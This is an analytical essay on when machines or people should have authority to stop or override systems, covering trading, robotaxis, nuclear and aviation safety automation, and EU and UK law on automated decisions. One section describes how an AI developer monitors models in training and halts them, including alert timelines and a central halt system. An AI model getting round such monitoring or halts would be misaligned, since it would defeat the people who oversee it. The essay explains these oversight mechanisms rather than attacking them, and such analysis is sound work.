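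From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. At the open, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

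Knight's staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the cause while the servers were still trading. In one attempted repair, it removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. Disconnecting the servers would have been fairly safe, because a disconnected server sends no orders and customers could have used other brokers. The staff needed permission to disconnect them before finding the cause.

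Even a well-drilled team would have taken a minute or two, and the unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. An automatic block at that limit could have stopped the trading in about a second. A limit that tight might also have interrupted legitimate business, but Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

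### Why market halts are automatic

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated, before they reach the market. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year.

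The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, though the SEC's order held that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Since 2018, European Union rules have explicitly required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Many US exchanges offer brokers a similar switch. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought before someone used it.

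Exchanges also have to deal with crashes that no single firm can stop. Except late in the afternoon, US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. If it reaches 20 percent at any time of day, they close for the rest of the day. The exchanges adopted the first version of these rules after the crash of October 1987. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020.

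These halts are automatic partly because prices can collapse before officials work out what is happening. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a five-second automatic pause in the main S&P 500 futures contract was enough for its price to begin recovering. A fixed threshold also means that no official has to choose between investors who want to sell and investors who would gain from a halt. People still exercise authority in advance by deciding how large a fall should trigger a halt and how long it should last.

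Regulators can choose poor thresholds for halting a market. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closing the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The rules closed the market on two of their first four days, and regulators then suspended them. Many analysts thought the thresholds had made the falls worse, because traders rushed to sell before trading stopped.

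### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis have a good crash record, but stopping them leaves cars in the road, a problem that a stock exchange doesn't have when it stops trading. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On one day, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights, but they sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind and the cars had to wait for answers.

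Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator more detail. San Francisco's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on records from the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights go out. | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. | SFMTA |
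| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal. | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes. | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day. | SFMTA |

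Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights. An article by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFCTA reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March and said the surge in requests had slowed its answers on the hotline too. The delays made it hard for the city to report blocked streets while Waymo was struggling to move its cars.

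Waymo wouldn't tell the hearing how many cars it has for each remote worker, but invented figures can show how quickly a team can fall behind. Suppose 800 cars share 40 workers, each of whom can answer one request a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute and the workers answer almost at once. If a blackout makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the workers can still answer only 40 requests a minute. Each car then waits ten minutes for every ten it drives, so at any moment half the fleet is stopped and blocking the road. Twice as many workers could nearly eliminate the wait, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

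Suspending the service didn't clear the streets either, because the cars still had to get to a depot or a parking space. Waymo could probably have moved them more easily at three o'clock, before the requests backed up. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might therefore have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

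A similar stoppage in China seems to have started with the technology itself. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that police suspected a system failure and said nobody was hurt. China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. This limited how many cars could fail together in future, and did so without stranding more passengers.

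Waymo's staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. Marking an area this way gives the cars more authority, which makes sense if waiting for a person was more dangerous than letting the cars decide. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

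### Stopping a system and consenting to an action

Waymo's cars mostly stalled because they were waiting for a person's consent, not because anyone had ordered them to stop. A system that needs consent, such as a doctor's approval for each renewal, may do too little if nobody responds, while one that people can only veto may do too much.

Requiring a person's consent before a system acts suits actions that are rare and impossible to undo. Nuclear launch is a clear case because nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a power to stop the system after launch would be worthless. In the United States, only the president can order a launch, and crews then have to carry out the order.

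The best-known example in favour of human judgment is a Soviet false alarm. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

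Petrov was right to consider how unlikely an attack was. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand. Even if the system detects every real attack, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine.

However, a launch did not require Petrov's consent. His job was to judge the warning and report it, and the leaders above him might have doubted it too. The case is good evidence for having a person assess the signal using facts that the machine ignores, but weaker evidence that a human veto over launch prevented a war. A single success also can't show how reliably other officers would have judged the same alarm.

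In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement is narrower because it doesn't mention the information the decision depends on. Russia didn't join either statement, and neither includes a way to check compliance.

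A promise to require a person's consent also doesn't guarantee careful thought. A president might have about ten minutes to respond to a warning. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgment. The paper distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing the machine so that people can trust it. A nuclear warning system needs both, because a person who has to consent within minutes has little time to discover that the warning is wrong.

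### Power, water and fuel

Operators of essential services often can't simply switch a system off. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so its operators may have to cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force found that an Ohio utility's alarm software had failed without its operators realising, and that cutting off enough customers in northern Ohio in time would have kept the blackout from spreading. It recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut customers off under approved guidelines. Even operators who act correctly can expect complaints from the people who lose power.

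Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, had given its control room that authority. According to its chief executive's Senate testimony, an employee found a ransom note from hackers just before 5 am on 7 May 2021. Staff began shutting the pipeline down about an hour later, at about 5:55, and had stopped all 5,500 miles of it by 6:10.

The shutdown itself caused harm. The hackers had attacked Colonial's business computers, and the company stopped the pipeline in case they could also reach its controls. It didn't begin restarting the pipeline for five days, and many filling stations ran out of petrol. Colonial may still have been right to stop it, because it didn't know how far the hackers had got. But a full account of harm should include the harm caused by having the system off, which the simple formula omits.

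In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published guidance on using AI in the systems that run physical equipment, such as power stations and waterworks. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety, plan for the AI's failure and preserve the skills needed to work without it. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. A water company that follows this advice would make sure its staff can still set chlorine doses by hand. The guidance is voluntary, so its value depends on whether companies pay for staff and practice, as Bainbridge urged in 1983.

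### Halting models at an AI developer

AI developers have begun to set up similar arrangements for models still in training or testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

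Those 35 seconds cover only the last step of the chain. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If each step took the full time, the job would stop after just over an hour, and the switch would account for about 1 percent of the delay. A faster switch would hardly help, but better monitoring or a quicker decision could save many minutes. Knight had nothing like the rule for doubtful alarms, which is sensible because it makes staff stop the system when they can't explain what is happening.

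OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself breaks down. Stopping is a reasonable safe state for research, where a halt mostly wastes time and money. The same design in a fleet of taxis could leave every car stopped in traffic.

People must also decide whether to restart a system they have stopped. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face last summer, OpenAI paused some research jobs and examined each one before letting it resume. It has since moved towards requiring consent as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue the most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by reward).

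In all these arrangements, the company decides when to stop its own models and loses time and revenue when it does. CPO Magazine describes a US bill that would involve the Department of Homeland Security in shutting down a dangerous model and fine a developer up to $20 million a day for failing to comply. An outside official would have less reason to worry about those losses, but would still depend on the developer's staff to report the problem and shut down the model.

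## Protective machines that overrule their operators

The power to stop a machine can itself be dangerous. Engineers have built systems for nuclear power stations and aircraft that act to prevent a disaster and temporarily take priority over people. These systems are the strongest evidence against a general human override, because many of them guard against the mass harm that the second half of the two-part rule addresses.

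### Why a reactor shutdown runs to completion

A reactor's protection system monitors a few quantities, such as the pressure and temperature of the cooling water and the rate of the nuclear reaction. If one of them crosses a preset limit, the system drops control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. In many reactors electromagnets hold the rods up, so a power failure also makes them fall. Just after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 6 percent of the heat it produces at full power, so the protection system can also start emergency cooling pumps.

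The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants these protective actions to finish once they have begun. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells reviewers to look for seal-in features, which keep an action going even if the signal that started it disappears. A protective action often removes its own trigger. For example, if pumps start because the pressure is low, the water they add raises the pressure, and without a seal-in they might stop before adding enough. A seal-in also prevents a hasty operator from cancelling the action halfway.

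Under the same guidance, no single failure may prevent the protection from working. Designers have to set the limits far enough from normal operation that false shutdowns are rare, and far enough from danger that the protective action starts in time. The sensors must measure the hazard directly where feasible.

Operators keep the power to start a shutdown by hand. They had to use it twice within a few days in February 1983 at the Salem plant in New Jersey, when the automatic shutdown failed because both of the circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. The second breaker was a backup for the first, but poor maintenance had affected both. The NRC then required plants to show that they tested this equipment after maintenance, before returning it to service.

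Operators can shut down a reactor that the machine has left running, but they can't stop the machine from shutting one down. This one-way override makes sense because shutting down is nearly always the safer choice.

### Three Mile Island

Operators had more freedom over the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the plant lost its main supply of water to the steam generators at about 4 am on 28 March 1979. The turbine and reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. A light in the control room led the staff to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve's electric power was off.

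About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started the emergency pumps, which sent in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Within another three minutes, the operators had turned one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than about 100 gallons a minute. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure, fill with water, and its gauge showed the level rising. They took a high level there to mean that water covered the core. No instrument showed the water level in the core, which was falling.

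The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and about half of the core melted. If the operators had left the pumps running, the accident would have been minor. Very little radiation escaped. The roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The NRC reports no detectable effects on health.

The accident is good evidence for letting emergency cooling run, but it doesn't show that the automatic system diagnosed the situation better than people did. The pumps responded to pressure, which happened to be the more informative signal. No automatic system closed off the leak, and the operators eventually did so by shutting a backup valve. They had the authority to protect the plant and intended to, but they lacked the knowledge they needed.

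The NRC later demanded better training, instruments and emergency drills. In April 1979 it also told operators of similar reactors to keep automatic cooling on, generally for at least 20 minutes and until the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. They could still turn the pumps off, but only after a measurement showed it was safe.

### Collision avoidance, step by step

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control.

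1. About once a second, it sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply with their altitude, and the delay in the reply gives their distance.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left before the aircraft are closest. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each are less than nine nautical miles apart with 35 seconds to go.
3. Between 20 and 48 seconds ahead, depending on altitude, it alerts the pilots to the other aircraft.
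4. If the two would still pass too close, it tells the pilots to climb or descend, 15 to 35 seconds ahead. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange messages so that one crew gets a climb and the other a descent.
5. The pilots are expected to begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds. When the danger has passed, they return to the altitude the controller gave them.

In most aircraft the pilots fly the manoeuvre, so the machine has priority over the air traffic controller without flying the aircraft. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute for the last 30 seconds moves 750 feet. If one jet descends at that rate while the other climbs equally fast, they gain 1,500 feet of separation, but they gain none if both descend at that rate.

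On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two stations, with equipment degraded by maintenance, and noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft descended, and they collided.

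The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but the crew had already started to descend. The controller, who didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, soon repeated his instruction to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

German investigators concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. Following the controller would probably have worked too, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Überlingen is therefore stronger evidence that crews need one clear rule about which to follow than that the machine has better judgment.

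In 2002 there was no clear rule on whether pilots should follow the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) or the controller when the two conflicted. International guidance was incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual gave great weight to the controller. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports the instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the risk of collision has passed.

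Making TCAS the authority was sensible because the units on the two aircraft can coordinate their instructions within seconds, while a controller has to speak to each crew in turn. Engineers still had to prepare for crews who disobey, so a later version of the software is better at reversing its instructions when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

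The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes the controls to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. These crashes usually happen because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out during a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to them.

The system projects the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that the rate of these crashes among military aircraft had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. An unconscious pilot can't respond to an alarm, and pilots turned off systems that gave too many false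 alarms.

To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, the engineers had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. A recovery was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still succeed. By then, any pilot able to act would normally have done so.

The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that damaged the jet or spoiled its missions would soon be switched off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust. They also warned that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more recklessly.

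Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that testing finished in 2010 with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, and planned tests can't cover everything that happens in service.

The system entered service in 2014. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said that it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). This is the manufacturer's count, and counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious. The US Navy is also about to install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

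A pilot can override an automatic recovery or switch the system off beforehand. Allowing the override reduces the system's protection only slightly, because the pilots who most need the system are unable to override it. A pilot who is awake but disoriented could still cancel a necessary recovery.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a machine repeatedly acts against its pilots on bad information. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

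On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta repeatedly activated MCAS. The captain could counter each push with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could push again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The same aircraft had suffered the same fault a day earlier, but that crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that MCAS used and landed safely.

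A crew could therefore override MCAS, but first had to work out that they needed to. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual. In its safety assessment, it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds, and it tested that assumption in simulators without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The crew had to make sense of a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings while the nose kept dropping.

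On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its pilots knew about the procedure and cut power to the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. The power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the US ban lasted 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It can act only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column.

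IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, holds that pilots must be able to override or disengage automation instantly. Its position paper, *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, asks for an immediate way to undo automatic changes. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, similarly advise designers to make machines defer to people and be no more assertive than necessary. The MAX crashes support this advice for systems that can themselves cause a crash. But applying it to a reactor's emergency cooling would restore the freedom that the operators at Three Mile Island misused.

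### When a machine should have priority

The difference between these cases comes down to what a person's power to cancel would gain and lose. Some protective actions are needed and some are false alarms. Suppose that a share *g* of them are needed, and that a person with the power to cancel would stop a share *a* of the needed ones and a share *b* of the false alarms. If cancelling a needed action does harm *L*, and letting a false alarm run does harm *C*, the power to cancel does more harm than good when

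*g* × *a* × *L* > (1 − *g*) × *b* × *C*.

Suppose one in 100 automatic reactor shutdowns prevents a $10 billion accident, and the rest are false alarms that each cost $2 million in lost electricity. Operators who could cancel shutdowns would stop 90 percent of the false alarms, but also 5 percent of the needed shutdowns. Averaged over all shutdowns, this would save about $1.8 million in lost electricity per shutdown but add $5 million in accident costs. Operators therefore shouldn't have the power to cancel, even though more than 99.9 percent of their cancellations would be correct.

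A false alarm from MCAS could bring down the aircraft, so *C* was enormous. Cancelling MCAS when it was needed would usually have done much less harm, because the software was there to improve handling in unusual conditions. The calculation therefore strongly favours giving pilots an easy way to cancel it.

Under this formula, several conditions favour the machine. When people have only seconds to decide, they are worse at telling needed actions from false alarms, so *a* rises and *b* falls. A hazard that instruments can measure, several independent sensors and a long record of reliable operation all raise *g*. A safe action known in advance keeps *C* low, because even a false alarm leaves people in a safe state.

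| | Reactor shutdown | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person to act | Seconds to minutes | 15–35 seconds | About 1.5 seconds | Seconds for each push |
| What it measures | Pressure, temperature, reaction rate | Distance and altitude | Flight path over a terrain map | Angle of the nose to the airflow |
| Protection against bad data | Several separate channels | Both aircraft measure and coordinate | Margins for errors in sensors and map | None: one sensor |
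| Cost of a false alarm | Lost electricity | A short detour | An interrupted mission | Possible crash |
| What people can do | Start it, but not interrupt it | Refuse only if obeying is dangerous | Override it or switch it off | Counter it or cut its power, if they diagnose it |

These are the typical consequences of an unneeded intervention, and some could be worse. A needless TCAS descent could create a conflict with a third aircraft, and losing a reactor's output during an electricity shortage could contribute to a blackout. An unneeded fly-up could injure a pilot who was turned around in the seat. Designers have to check that the "safe" action is still safe in such situations.

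Reliability is also hard to establish when the same software runs every backup. The NRC warns that a programming error could defeat redundant equipment in a digital protection system, much as poor maintenance defeated both breakers at Salem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2016 design standard, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, requires experts independent of the designer and supplier to assess computers in safety systems. If they can't show that the equipment is reliable enough, the plant needs another way to do the same job. The plant must also prevent its everyday control systems from interfering with its safety systems.

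The conditions apply beyond engineering, but few decisions about people meet them all. A prescription system that blocked dangerous doses would measure a definite hazard and take a fairly safe action, holding the prescription until someone has checked it. But the doctor usually has hours rather than seconds, so there is little reason to prevent a doctor from releasing the prescription after a second opinion. A bail hearing has no hazard that can be measured this way and no action that is safe for everyone. The success of reactor shutdowns is therefore weak evidence that judges should have to obey a machine.

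### Do these cases refute the two-part rule?

If "human override" in the second half of the rule means a case override, these examples show that the second half doesn't hold in general. A reactor accident could harm a whole region, yet it is safer if operators can't interrupt a shutdown. Airline passengers are safer if controllers can't contradict TCAS. The number of people at risk doesn't determine whether the person or the machine should prevail in the moment, because a larger potential disaster also makes a mistaken override more harmful.

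Defenders of the rule can reply that people keep authority at another level. Engineers choose the limits, regulators certify the system, and either can withdraw it. The operator gives up control for seconds or minutes, under limits that other people set when they had time to think. On this view, the second half of the rule is about the authority to stop whole systems. The grounding of the 737 MAX is a good example, because regulators could protect passengers on every aircraft that shared the flaw, which no individual pilot could do.

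This reply works for nuclear plants and TCAS, where people used their authority to correct flaws that accidents had revealed. It is much weaker for the MAX. In December 2018, after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The agency had the authority to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash, about three months later, killed all 157 people on board.

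People can also be too slow to let a good machine act. Auto GCAS was working in tests in the early 1990s, but Shapiro reports that the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of crash data. In 2003 a military doctor, Pete Mapes, found that the analysis had not compared deaths with hours flown. The system entered service in 2014. Some pilots who died in the meantime would probably have survived with it, but nobody counts their deaths as failures of human authority.

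The reply also risks making the rule empty. People design every machine and could in principle withdraw it. If that counted as a human override, even a system that nobody could stop in time would have one. For the rule to exclude anything, defenders must also require an evaluator independent of the manufacturer, reports of false activations as well as accidents, and someone able to withdraw the system before the next failure. Boeing and its regulator lacked some of these safeguards for MCAS.

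Responsibility doesn't automatically pass to those institutions. In JDA Solutions' *PSU Aeronautical Professor points the ODYSSEY to an AI system*, aeronautics professor Pritchett observes that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for the flight. Holding the pilot responsible is reasonable when the pilot can see what the automation is doing and disengage it, but unfair when the crew first learns how a system works when it fails.

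The second half of the rule should therefore be narrower. When a measured hazard leaves only seconds to act and a proven safe action exists, the machine's decision should stand until that action is complete. People should still be able to start the action themselves if the machine fails to, as the operators did at Salem. They also need the power to take the machine out of service, and an organisation that will use that power after the first serious warning.

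## What laws say about who must decide

Regulators can ground an aircraft or suspend a prescription service only because a law gives them that power. Other laws determine when a person must take part in a decision. Some of these apply because the decision seriously affects someone, some because a system could endanger the public, and some because the task belongs to a profession. Few depend on whether the machine does better than people, which is the test in the first part of the two-part rule.

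### Decisions with serious effects on a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts automated decisions about people. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing people's behaviour solely by automated processing.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement and that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or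 the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

None of these conditions concerns accuracy. If a lender's software wrongly refuses 2 percent of good applicants and its staff wrongly refuse 4 percent, Article 22 still restricts only the software. A government that accepted the first half of the two-part rule could use the second exception by passing a law that authorises the machine wherever it performs better than people in tests.

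An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding an employee who approves everything. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites EU guidelines that rule out "fabricating human involvement" for this purpose. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking this rule, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique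 Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. The authority didn't have to show that the software accused innocent drivers more often than a person would have.

### When a score is already the decision

Many organisations buy a score from one company and leave the final decision to their own staff. A German case tested whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers this arrangement. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. It gave her only a general outline and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

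In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains the court's two main arguments. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so in practice the score determined the outcome. Second, the judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would owe the loan applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't explain a score it had not calculated. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban in principle on such decisions, which applies even if nobody objects.

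Under this judgment, an employee's signature on a refusal doesn't make the decision a human one if the employee nearly always follows the score. This is a realistic view of how people use scores, but it considers only how much influence the score has, not whether that influence is justified. Staff who follow a score in 97 percent of cases may be careless, or they may have checked each case and found the score right. A court could tell the difference only by learning what they did when the score was wrong.

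In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. Organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person. If they claim a trade secret, they must put that claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. Without such an explanation, people have little chance of showing that a score was wrong.

### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with the less strict Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now automate significant decisions without relying on a contract, a law or consent, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. According to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, the safeguards in Article 22C allow people to make representations,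 ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision. The Act also allows ministers to define when human involvement counts as meaningful.

According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, these rules don't apply if a person meaningfully reviews a case before the decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. If the machine decides alone, the organisation must offer safeguards, including human review afterwards.

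Review afterwards helps only those who ask for it. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 100 of them ask for a review and the reviewers correct 80 of those cases, 920 wrongful refusals still stand. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, most people never replied to the department. The British rules fit the first half of the two-part rule better than the EU's, because they let a good machine decide without a special legal ground. But they don't require the organisation to show that its machine does better than people, so a bad machine can also decide.

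The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states in *Meaningful human involvement* that human involvement in hiring must extend to every candidate, not only those with high scores. If managers read only the top 50 of 500 applications, the software alone has rejected the other 450. Helping to design the scoring model doesn't count as involvement. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* quotes its conclusion that many employers who automate recruitment probably make solely automated decisions. Employers often didn't realise this.

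### Parliament's test of meaningful involvement

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that British law doesn't adequately protect people from harm by AI. The report found, as quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

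The committee's standard covers how the reviewer thinks as well as what the reviewer is allowed to do, so even conscientious people may fail it. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who had recorded their own answers first still deferred to a failing machine. An employer could meet the standard more reliably by having one person decide without seeing the machine's answer and another settle any disagreement, but using the machine would then save the employer little.

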